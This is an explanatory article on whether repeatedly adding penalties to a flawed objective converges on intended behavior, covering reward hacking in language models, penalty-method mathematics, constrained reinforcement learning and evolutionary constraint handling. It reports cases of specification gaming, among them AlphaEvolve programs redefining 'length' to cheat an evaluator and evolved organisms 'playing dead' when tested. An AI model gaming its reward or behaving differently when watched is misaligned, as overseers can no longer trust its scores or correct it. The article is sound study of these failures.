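# Does Repeatedly Patching an Objective with Penalties Converge on the Intended Behavior?

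## What is patching an objective, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Patching an objective means repairing a flawed scoring rule after an optimizer has exploited it. A designer writes a score, lets a search or training process maximize it, and finds that the resulting behavior scores well but is not what they wanted. The designer then changes the score, most often by subtracting points for the unwanted behavior, and runs the process again. Researchers have repaired robots' rewards this way for at least two decades, and they now do the same with language models. The open question is whether the repairs end, and whether the final behavior is what the designer intended.

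The *intended behavior* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy objective* is the written or learned score that the optimizer maximizes. An *exploit* is a behavior that scores well on the proxy objective but poorly against the intended behavior, and *reward hacking* is the process by which an optimizer finds and adopts exploits. DeepMind (2020) used the related name "specification gaming" and compared it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get marks for correct answers without learning the material. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose designer wants everything put back where it belongs. If the reward depends on how little clutter is visible, the robot can earn it by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

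DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of exploits by 2020. Dharna and colleagues add 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, many of them exploits. Both collect striking cases, so they show that exploits occur in many kinds of system, but not how often.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as an output's true value minus its proxy score. A gap does no harm by itself, because a proxy that scores every output three points too high still ranks the best one first. The harm begins when the proxy ranks a worse output above a better one, and it tends to grow as optimization gets stronger. According to the paper, high proxy scores accompany real quality early in training. Later, the model reaches outputs that are rare in the data behind the score, and superficial features can dominate how those outputs are scored.

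### How a language model learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to increase that reward. When the system is a language model, the model is the *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs. One sampled output or episode is a *rollout*, which may be a single reply, a program, or a long series of actions on a computer.

The number attached to a rollout usually comes from one of two places. A *checkable reward* comes from a program, such as a set of unit tests for code or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. A *reward model* is a model that developers train on human preferences to score outputs. Its training data are pairs of responses with a mark showing which one people preferred. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ is

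$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred response, and a lead of two points to 88%.

Developers use reward models for tasks like counseling or fiction, where no program can check the result. But checkable rewards are proxies too. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker looking only at the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning. Reward models have other weaknesses, such as a learned bias toward an authoritative tone.

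Training then shifts the policy toward the rollouts that scored higher. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a widely used version. The policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for the same input, and the *advantage* of each one is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g .$$

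The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 inputs and 16 rollouts per input. The score can act directly on a behavior only once it appears in a rollout. Because the comparison is relative, a decent rollout's advantage falls when enough of the rollouts it is compared with contain an exploit.

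Many training pipelines also subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting far from the starting model. This penalty is not a patch in the sense used here, because it is in place before anyone has seen an exploit.

### The patch loop

A *patch* is a change a designer makes to the proxy objective in response to an observed exploit, usually an added penalty. To apply a penalty, the designer needs a *detector*, which is any program, model or person that decides whether a rollout contains a given exploit. Let $h_j(y)$ equal 1 if detector $j$ finds its exploit in output $y$, and 0 otherwise. The *penalty weight* $\lambda$ is the amount subtracted from the score for a violation. The loop starts at $t=0$ with the original score $R_0$ and runs as follows.

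1. Optimize: train or search until the process settles on outputs with a high score $R_t$.
2. Inspect those outputs against the intended behavior. If nothing is wrong with them, stop.
3. Name the exploit, and build a detector $h_{t+1}$ for it.
4. Subtract a weighted penalty: $R_{t+1}(y) = R_t(y) - \lambda\, h_{t+1}(y)$.
5. Increase $t$ by one and return to step 1.

After $t$ rounds the optimizer faces

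$$R_t(y) = R_0(y) - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{t} h_j(y).$$

Baldo and colleagues write their training reward in nearly the same form. One language model identifies exploits during training, and another acts as the detector.

Steps 2 and 3 discover a requirement, and step 4 enforces it once somebody has written it down. Even an excellent method of enforcement can leave the problem of discovering requirements unsolved. The loop can also stop too early, because step 2 ends it when the inspector sees nothing wrong, and an inspector can miss things.

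Designers often write penalties in advance against exploits they know from earlier training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) includes such a reward for a single calculus problem. The right answer, 117, earns 1.0, a known near miss, 118, earns 0.6, and other attempts earn partial credit for their steps. Policies tend to collect partial credit by repeating early steps, so the reward subtracts 0.3 when an attempt goes in circles without reaching the exact answer. It subtracts another 0.5 when the attempt does not end with an answer in the required format. The total cannot fall below zero, so the penalties have less effect on the weakest attempts. For example, a circling attempt with 0.2 of partial credit loses 0.2 instead of 0.3, and one with no credit loses nothing.

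### Two cases

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on board a small robot. According to the public list *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot had three actions (turn left, turn right, move forward) and earned reward for staying on a track. The designer expected it to drive forward and follow the curves. Instead, it learned to alternate left and right turns, which moved it slowly backwards in a zigzag along a straight section, where it could keep earning reward without following any curves.

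The obvious repair was to reward the robot for its position along the track, but its limited sensors made this infeasible. The patch instead gave an extra reward for the action of moving forward. This is a bonus, but over runs of a fixed length it is equivalent to a penalty, because adding one point for each forward move ranks behaviors exactly as subtracting one point for each turn does. The example also shows that a patch depends on what the designer can detect, since the system could register forward motion but not the intended progress around the track.

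A current example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose edits to a program and an evaluation function scores each version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who used it on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but candidate programs still got around it. One program defined a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". A participant said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes", and another had often thought a run was going well when in fact "it was cheating". Users typically launched an exploratory experiment, watched it, and restarted a modified version. One representative participant did a series of short runs on a single problem, changing the setup along the way, before the runs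 that lasted several days.

The same interviews also describe the other kind of penalty, one for a fault that was known from the start. One user was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional shape) that together slice every edge. Scoring only complete solutions gave the search too little feedback. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed allowing incomplete solutions, with a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could move through them while still favoring complete ones. Everyone already knew that missed edges were unacceptable, and the only difficulty was how to penalize them. In the earlier example, nobody had thought to require that a list's reported length match its actual length.

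Bäuerle and colleagues' interface also had a critique agent, a language model whose prompt contained exploit patterns the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. The agent checked each setup before the expensive search began. Participants found it useful, but new exploits still commonly emerged during the runs. A list of past exploits evidently prevents some repeats but is incomplete.

The mathematicians in these interviews also often worked out what they wanted by seeing what they got, which Bäuerle and colleagues call "intentmaking". This means some revisions changed the target rather than correcting the proxy. The study is qualitative and does not report how many rounds of repair a typical problem took. Several participants published papers on their findings, so at least some of these loops ended in usable results. Experts in this field can check a finished construction independently of the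 score that led to it.

### Four programs

Suppose, for example, that an optimizer can produce only four programs. The honest one scores 8 on the proxy objective and is worth 8 to the designer. Exploits A, B and C score 10, 9.5 and 9, and each is worth 0. The penalty weight is 5, and every detector works perfectly.

| Program | Worth to designer | Original score | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
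|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Exploit A | 0 | **10** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploit B | 0 | 9.5 | **9.5** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exploit C | 0 | 9 | 9 | **9** | 4 |

The best-scoring program in each column is in bold. The first run ends at A, the second at B, the third at C, and the fourth at the honest program. The loop works here, but the value of the winning program goes 0, 0, 0, 8, so the designer gains nothing from the first two patches. After the second patch, the designer can't tell from the results that one more will be enough, because they would look the same if thirty exploits remained.

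Group comparison measures each program's reward against the group average. If a policy samples each program once, the average original reward is 9.125 and the honest program's advantage is −1.125, so the first update makes honest work less likely. After one patch, the average falls to 7.875 and the honest program's advantage rises to +0.125. Training now reinforces it slightly, but reinforces B and C much more, with advantages of 1.625 and 1.125. The honest program has the largest advantage in the group only after the third patch.

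The result depends on the penalty weight and the detectors. A leads the honest program by 2 points, so any weight above 2 would put A behind. With a weight of 1.5, A would still score 8.5 after its penalty and win the final round. A detector that flags the wrong program does more damage. If the detector for C also flagged the honest program, the honest score would drop to 3, and A would win with 5, even after its own penalty.

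Detectors can also stop working as the optimizer adapts, even when the requirement is clear from the beginning. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a researcher who wanted to limit how fast digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and "play dead" there. The researcher then randomized the environment's inputs to prevent this, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test.

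### Three meanings of convergence

People who say that patching "converges" may have any of three things in mind.

The optimizer may converge on the best solution of a fixed penalized objective, in the ordinary sense of numerical optimization. The score $R_t$ stops rising because the process has found the maximum or come close to it. In the example, the run after the first patch converges in this sense on exploit B.

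If the list of requirements is known, the penalty weights may settle. A designer who does not know how heavily to penalize a violation can raise the weight while violations persist and stop when they disappear. Suppose the list contains only exploit A. Any weight above 0.5 drops A below B, so the optimizer stops choosing A and the designer has no reason to adjust the weight further. The listed violation is gone, but the winning program is still worth nothing. Proofs about penalties for known constraints concern these first two meanings of convergence, and they take the list as given.

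Third, convergence can mean that the list of penalties becomes complete enough that the optimum is intended behavior. In symbols, there is some round $T$ after which the designer would accept every output that maximizes $R_T$. The question of whether patching converges on the intended behavior uses this third meaning.

To be "complete enough", the list only has to include exploits that outscore the best honest solution. In the example, an exploit that scores 7 doesn't need a patch, because the honest program scores higher. If the honest program had scored 6, that exploit would have needed one. The length of the list therefore depends partly on how well the original proxy rewards honest work.

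Whether the loop meets this demand also depends on what the optimizer can find. Add a fifth program to the example, exploit D, worth 0 with a score of 8.5, and suppose that the search is too weak to find it. After three patches the loop stops at the honest program, and the designer sees nothing left to patch. But D is the true maximum of $R_3$, and a stronger search, or a longer run of the same one, would find it. A loop may therefore stop only because the current optimizer can't find the remaining exploits, and the next optimizer might find them. Wang and colleagues are concerned with this third sense of convergence when they call ad-hoc patches insufficient against reward hacking in large models, since they expect more capable policies to find more of the proxy's errors.

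A designer can easily mistake the first two kinds of convergence for the third, because they produce the signals visible during training. A flat reward curve suggests that the optimizer has settled, and a violation rate near zero suggests that the weights are high enough to deter the listed exploits. An unlisted exploit disturbs neither signal, because it scores well by definition and no detector checks for it. Evidence about the third kind has to come from outside $R_t$. Baldo and colleagues, for example, test their policies on separate benchmarks as an estimate of true quality, and treat a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward-model score as a sign of reward hacking. A benchmark is also a proxy, but the policy has not trained against it, so training is less likely to have exploited its errors.

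## If every requirement is known, do penalties lead to the right solution?

Suppose the designer has discovered every requirement and written each one down correctly, so only enforcement is left. Penalties can then lead to the right solution if they have the right form and the optimizer is good enough at minimizing them. Mathematicians have studied enforcement by penalties since the 1940s.

A *constraint* is a requirement with a stated level that a solution must meet, whatever its score. A solution is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint on the current list. Optimization texts usually minimize a cost $f$ instead of maximizing a score, which only changes the sign. The constrained problem is then

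$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The classical penalty method replaces it with a problem that has no constraints,

$$\min_x f(x) + c\,p(x),$$

where $c$ is the penalty weight and $p$ is zero at every feasible point and positive everywhere else. A common choice is the sum of the squared violations, $\sum_i \max(0, g_i(x))^2$. This kind of penalty charges only for violation, so a solution that meets a requirement with room to spare earns nothing extra.

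### Weights that grow without limit

An early version of the idea comes from mechanics. Courant (1943), in *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, considered a membrane whose edge is clamped so that it can't move. He replaced the clamp with elastic forces that add energy in proportion to the squared movement of the edge, multiplied by a parameter. When the parameter is large, even a small movement adds a lot of energy, so the edge barely moves. As the parameter tends to infinity, the membrane's behavior approaches that of a clamped one. Courant regarded rigid constraints in general as idealized limits of very large restoring forces.

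The modern convergence theorem has the same form. Let the weights $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$ grow to infinity, and let $x_k$ be an exact global minimizer of the penalized problem with weight $c_k$. Then every limit point of the sequence $x_k$ (every point that some subsequence converges to) is a global solution of the constrained problem. Nocedal and Wright (2006) prove this for equality constraints and squared violations in the textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013) give a version for inequality constraints in *Lecture 16*, which holds for any continuous penalty of the kind above.

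The proof is short. The true solution $x^*$ pays no penalty, so the minimizer $x_k$ cannot have a higher penalized cost than $f(x^*)$:

$$f(x_k) + c_k\,p(x_k) \le f(x^*), \qquad \text{hence} \qquad p(x_k) \le \frac{f(x^*) - f(x_k)}{c_k}.$$

As $c_k$ grows, the right-hand side of the second inequality shrinks to zero, so the limit is feasible. The first inequality implies that $f(x_k)$ never exceeds $f(x^*)$, so the value of $f$ at the limit is no higher than at the best feasible solution. According to Venkatraman and Lakshmanan's notes, the violation never increases and $f$ never decreases as the weight rises. The sequence usually approaches the solution from the infeasible side.

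The need for exact global minimizers is hard to meet in practice. Nocedal and Wright show that with approximate minimization, the sequence can settle at an infeasible point where small changes no longer reduce the violation. The penalized problem may also have no minimum at all. In one of their examples, the problem is to minimize $-5x_1^2 + x_2^2$ subject to $x_1 = 1$, and the solution is $(1, 0)$. But if the penalty is $\tfrac{c}{2}(x_1-1)^2$ with $c$ below 10, the gain from violating the constraint grows faster than the penalty, so an optimizer can lower the penalized objective without limit.

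### Exact penalties

A one-variable problem shows how much the form of the penalty matters. The goal is to minimize $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$. Without the constraint, the minimum would be at $x = 2$. With it, the solution is $x = 1$, the allowed point closest to 2.

With a quadratic penalty, the optimizer minimizes $(x-2)^2 + c\max(0, x-1)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \frac{2+c}{1+c},$$

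which exceeds the limit by $1/(1+c)$. The violation shrinks as $c$ grows, but no finite weight removes it. If the penalty is instead proportional to the violation, $c\max(0,x-1)$, the minimizer is $2 - c/2$ until $c$ reaches 2, and exactly 1 from then on. The last column of the table drops the "max" and adds $c(x-1)$ whether or not $x$ violates the limit.

| Weight $c$ | Quadratic penalty | Proportional penalty | Weighted sum |
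|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | **1** | **1** |
| 10 | 1.09 | **1** | −3 |
| 100 | 1.01 | **1** | −48 |

A penalty is *exact* if, at some finite weight, minimizing the penalized objective gives the constrained solution. The weight required is related to the *Lagrange multiplier*, which is the rate at which the best achievable cost would fall if the designer relaxed the constraint slightly. With a limit of $b$ instead of 1, the best cost is $(b-2)^2$, which falls at a rate of 2 when $b = 1$, so the multiplier here is 2. Nocedal and Wright give the general result that, under standard conditions, a strict local solution of the constrained problem is a local minimizer of the penalized problem whenever the penalty is proportional to the violation and its weight exceeds the largest multiplier.

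Exact penalties of this type must have a kink at the boundary. A smooth penalty has zero slope where the violation begins, so the first tiny step past the boundary improves the objective by more than it adds in penalty. The optimizer therefore always ends up slightly past the boundary. With a kink, the penalty rises at full slope as soon as the violation begins.

A detector that returns 0 or 1 produces a third shape, a fixed penalty for any violation. In the same problem, the objective is $c$ at $x = 2$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so any weight $c$ above 1 makes $x = 1$ the global optimum. But the penalty is constant between 1 and 2, so it has no slope there, and gradient descent that starts at 1.8 goes to 2 however large the weight is. Reinforcement learning can avoid this failure by comparing sampled outputs, but only if some of the samples already comply.

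### Why not use an enormous weight?

In theory, any weight above a threshold will do, even a million, but a very large weight makes the optimization harder. In several dimensions, a large quadratic penalty creates a narrow valley along the edge of the feasible region. The curvature across the valley grows with $c$, while the curvature along the floor stays about the same. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep walls, so it moves very slowly along the floor. If the walls curve 1,000 times as sharply as the floor, a typical safe step size needs about 700 steps to halve the remaining distance. Nocedal and Wright recommend raising the weight in stages, starting each stage from the previous answer. They suggest multiplying it by about 10 when the last stage was easy to solve and by only 1.5 when it was hard.

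Neural networks have a similar problem. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares fixed and learned weights in training a model to repair damaged images. With the weight fixed at 1, the restoration loss early in training was substantially higher than with no penalty or with a learned weight. The paper's explanation is that large penalties amplify the constraints' gradients until they dominate the main objective. Raising the weight gradually can work for neural networks too. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), networks had to classify handwritten digits and reconstruct them to a required accuracy. Networks trained with gradually increasing weights classified well and satisfied many of the constraints over a wide range of settings, and the method failed only at extreme ones.

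*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) says that deep-learning practice largely ignores the difference between exact and inexact penalties. It also describes a failure that no penalty weight can fix. If a curve must always rise, the requirement applies at infinitely many points, but training checks only a finite grid of them. The penalty can therefore fall to zero on the grid while the network still violates the requirement between grid points, even though the requirement is fully known.

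### A fixed weighted sum solves a different problem

In the last column of the table, the designer adds the constraint function itself to the cost, with a fixed weight. Only $c = 2$ gives the right answer. With larger weights, the optimizer goes below the limit because doing so still lowers the total cost, and at $c = 100$ it ends at −48. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this "fixed weighted-sum penalization" is often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable.

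The method is justified for convex problems (roughly, those whose objective and feasible region are bowl-shaped, without separate valleys), because the constrained solution minimizes the weighted sum if the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier. The designer still has to find that weight. For non-convex problems there may be no such weight, as Ramirez and colleagues show with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The problem is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. On this interval the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is the largest allowed $x$, $\pi/6$ (about 0.52), where $\cos x$ is about 0.87.

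The weighted sum is $\cos x + c \sin x$. For every $c \ge 0$, this function curves downward over the whole interval, like an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. Its value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$.

- If $c < 1$, the minimizer is $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1, twice the limit.
- If $c > 1$, the minimizer is 0, where the sine is 0 and the cost is 1 instead of 0.87.
- If $c = 1$, the two ends tie, and $\pi/6$ is worse than both.

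The exact Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, doesn't help because it is below 1 and so leads to $\pi/2$. The same happens for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The reason is geometric. When plotted, the achievable pairs of cost and constraint value here form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Minimizing a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line, with a slope set by the weight, toward the origin until it last touches the curve. That last point of contact is always an end of the quarter circle, because the curve bulges away from the origin. In general, a weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the curve's *convex envelope*, the boundary formed by bridging its hollows with straight lines. Ramirez and colleagues note that a designer would need to know the curve near the limit to tell whether the desired solution lies in a hollow, which means solving the constrained problem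 first.

They explicitly exempt classical penalties from this criticism, and the example shows why. With the penalty $c\max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$, the penalized objective is 0.87 at the correct solution, $\pi/6$, and $0.5c$ at the violating endpoint, $\pi/2$, so any weight above 1.73 makes $\pi/6$ the global minimum. That threshold is three times the multiplier, 0.58, above which Nocedal and Wright's theorem guarantees only a local minimum. Between these two weights, $\pi/6$ is a local minimum, but the objective is lower at $\pi/2$. Even with a weight of 2, gradient descent that starts above about 1.11 converges to $\pi/2$.

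The patches in the loop look like weighted sums, since each subtracts a fixed weight times a detector's output. For an exploit that must never occur, this is equivalent to penalizing only the excess over a limit, because the limit is zero and the exploit's rate can't fall below it. The two methods differ when the acceptable rate is above zero. If a model may refuse at most 5% of harmless requests, a fixed penalty for each refusal keeps pushing the rate down below 5%, possibly making something else worse, whereas a penalty on the excess stops at 5%.

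### The cost of finding the weight

Ramirez and colleagues also measured how much trial and error it can take to find a fixed penalty weight. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active, and looked for a penalty weight that brought this share to within one percentage point of 50%. They started with one penalty weight that was too small and one that was too large, then repeatedly tried a value between the closest too-small and too-large ones found so far.

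| Training run | Penalty weight | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Each row was a full training run of 150 passes through the data. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had met such a target in a single run with a constrained method. The experiment is better evidence about how much work tuning takes than about performance, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. A designer who only needed to stay under 50% could have stopped after the second run.

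Ramirez and colleagues' other objection is that penalties weaken accountability. A constraint has a stated level, so anyone can check whether the model meets it and see when it has been relaxed. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

### Weights that adjust during training

The *Lagrangian* approach keeps the weighted sum but lets the weight change. The designer states the limit, and the training process adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ according to the violation it measures:

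$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\, g(x)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the solution violates the constraint, and falls when there is room to spare. A fixed weight is the special case $\eta = 0$.

In the example with $x \le 1$, the minimizer for a given multiplier is $2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the first answer is $x = 2$, which violates the limit by 1, so $\lambda$ becomes 1. The next answers are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, which approach the solution $x = 1$. The multipliers go to 1.5, 1.75 and onward toward 2, the weight that produces that solution.

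This simple version fails on the cosine–sine problem, where the weighted sum is lowest at an end for every value of $\lambda$. Ramirez and colleagues report that the updates either oscillate around the solution or get stuck at an end. They made the method converge by damping it, so that the multiplier depends on the current violation as well as the accumulated past ones. The damped method found the right answer at every limit they tested. It is equivalent to the *augmented Lagrangian* method, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Nocedal and Wright show that this combination converges without having to increase the weight indefinitely. In one of their two-variable examples, where the solution is $(-1, -1)$, a quadratic penalty with a weight of 1 gives about $(-1.1, -1.1)$. Adding a rough estimate of the multiplier improves this to $(-1.02, -1.02)$.

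Adaptive multipliers still require choosing a step size, but Ramirez and colleagues found this easier than choosing a penalty weight. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, requiring its average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights between 0 and 100, and none gave 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. With the same 20 numbers as step sizes, the Lagrangian method reached the 70% target 15 times, with 84% accuracy. Its multiplier settled at 1.83, between those two weights, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked. The Lagrangian method increased computing time per run by about 5% in this experiment and under 2% in the one with handwritten digits.

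Their argument applies only to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better, and that a moderately tuned fixed weight is often adequate. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, particularly when it estimates violations from small batches of data, and that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it in use. They reply that fixed penalties face the same noise, non-convexity and generalization problems. This seems right, but it means the constrained formulation improves the statement of the problem more reliably than it improves the solution. Developers have still used such multipliers at scale, including for safety thresholds in language models.

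### Randomized policies can close the gap

Reinforcement learning offers a partial defense of weighted sums. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, studied the problem of maximizing a policy's expected total reward $V_0(\pi)$ while keeping other expected totals $V_i(\pi)$ above stated levels $b_i$. For any set of nonnegative weights, the best value of

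$$V_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\bigl(V_i(\pi) - b_i\bigr)$$

is at least as high as the best constrained reward. The *duality gap* is the difference that remains when the weights make this bound as tight as possible. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

This is because policies can randomize. For any two policies, there is a third that visits each state-action pair at the average of their rates, so its totals are the average of theirs. These mixtures fill in the hollows of the trade-off curve.

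The cosine–sine problem shows the effect if $x$ may be random and the limit applies to the average sine. Choosing 0 half the time and $\pi/2$ half the time gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, well below the 0.87 of the best fixed choice. The weighted-sum bound with $\lambda = 1$ is also 0.5, so there is no gap. But half of the draws have a sine of 1, twice the limit. Compliance on average may be acceptable for energy use or a refusal rate. If an exploit must never occur, its average rate must be zero, which requires every output to be free of it, so randomizing doesn't help.

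A zero gap also guarantees the right value but not the right policy. At $\lambda = 1$, always choosing 0, always choosing $\pi/2$, and every mixture of the two have the same weighted score, so maximizing that score does not single out the mixture that meets the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) points out that solving a constrained problem may require randomness, although maximizing a single reward never does. Even with the optimal weights, an optimizer may therefore return a policy that breaks the constraints.

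Two years later, the same four researchers examined this difficulty in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In one task, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a place between them. If the weights on both requirements are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in between, which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, all policies tie. The researchers proved that the agent can still meet its requirements over the long run if the weights keep changing while it acts, switching it from one policy to another. The designer can't stop changing the weights and keep the current policy.

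This remains a practical problem. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), guarantees for methods that update the policy and the multipliers together typically cover a random mixture of all the policies produced during training, and any one of those policies may violate the constraints badly. A small bonus for randomness helps because it breaks the ties, leaving one best policy for each set of weights. With this bonus and a similar adjustment to the multipliers, Lu and colleagues proved that the final policy itself converges. Their proof covers policies that store a separate entry for each state and simple "log-linear" policies, but not deep neural networks in general.

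Paternain and colleagues did extend their own result to limited policies, including networks. Suppose the network can imitate any policy to within an error of $\epsilon$ in every state. The loss in value is then at most

$$\bigl(B_0 + \lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\bigr)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the size of the main reward and the constraint rewards, $\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly stricter version of the problem, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. For example, with both bounds equal to 1, multipliers that add up to 4, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.5, on a scale where total reward can reach 100. An error of 0.1 raises the bound to 50, which makes it nearly useless. Strict requirements tend to have large multipliers, so they make the bound weaker.

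In a small navigation test, an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when the researchers solved the problem exactly for each set of penalty weights, and shrank more slowly when they took one training step at a time. It grew as they made the policy coarser, and the coarsest policies never learned the task. The convergence proof also assumes that training gets close to the best possible policy for every set of penalty weights, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

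The gap can also become positive if the designer is unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and plans for the worst case. The gap is zero if the range shrinks to a single value and positive otherwise.

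## Why did evolutionary computation turn from penalties to feasibility-first rules?

Classical penalty methods usually follow slopes to minimize each penalized objective, but evolutionary algorithms need only a way to tell which of two solutions is better. An *evolutionary algorithm* starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones, and gives each a *fitness*, a score for how good it is. It selects the fitter candidates as parents, combines them into new candidates (*crossover*), changes some of these at random (*mutation*), and repeats this for many generations. Engineers often use these algorithms when a simulator, rather than a formula, determines whether a design meets its requirements.

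*Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) describes evolutionary algorithms as unconstrained optimization procedures, so users have to handle constraints themselves. Most did so by adding a penalty to the fitness. The most popular alternative is a *feasibility-first rule*, which ranks any feasible solution above any infeasible one and compares scores only among feasible ones. Like a penalty, this rule can enforce only the constraints that someone has already listed.

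### Static, dynamic, adaptive and death penalties

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is again the cost, $F(x)$ is the penalized cost, and $v_i(x) = \max(0, g_i(x))$ is the amount by which a candidate violates constraint $i$.

A *static* penalty keeps the same weights throughout the run. Homaifar and colleagues divided the violation of each constraint into levels and gave higher levels larger weights:

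$$F(x) = f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{k,i}\, v_i(x)^2,$$

where $k$ is the level that the violation falls into. With $m$ constraints and $l$ levels, the user must set $m(2l+1)$ parameters, because each constraint needs a number of levels, $l$ boundaries and $l$ weights. Six constraints with two levels each already require 30 parameters. Coello Coello considers this very high for such a small problem, and the user also has to know in advance how large the violations are likely to be.

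A *dynamic* penalty grows with the generation number $t$. Joines and Houck used

$$F(x) = f(x) + (Ct)^{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i(x)^{\beta},$$

with $C = 0.5$ and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal to 1 or 2. If $\alpha = 2$, the multiplier is 25 in generation 10 and 2,500 in generation 100. This resembles the classical method of raising the weight in stages, except that the weight rises on a timetable, whether or not the population has come close to the best solution for the current weight. Michalewicz tried the same settings on other problems and found that the search usually converged too early. It tended to end either at an infeasible solution or at a feasible one far from the optimum.

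Researchers also disagreed about how the weight should grow. Kazarlis and Petridis compared six growth schedules on two problems, one in scheduling and one in cutting, and got the best results from quadratic growth, where the weight rose with the square of the fraction of the run completed. Crossley and Williams tested several schedules on four engineering problems and found that quadratic growth did poorly and linear growth did best overall.

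An *adaptive* penalty responds to the search itself. In the version by Bean and Hadj-Alouane, a single weight $\lambda$ multiplies the violations and changes as follows:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \lambda_t/\beta_1 & \text{if the best candidate was feasible in each of the last } k \text{ generations,}\\ \beta_2\,\lambda_t & \text{if it was infeasible in each of them,}\\ \lambda_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

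Both factors are above 1, and they differ so that the weight doesn't cycle between the same values. Unlike the Lagrangian update, this rule ignores the size of the violation. The user no longer has to find the right weight, but must choose $k$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Coello Coello had met the same difficulty in his own work, where using a second population to evolve the penalty weights introduced four new parameters.

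The *death* penalty rejects every infeasible candidate:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is feasible,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

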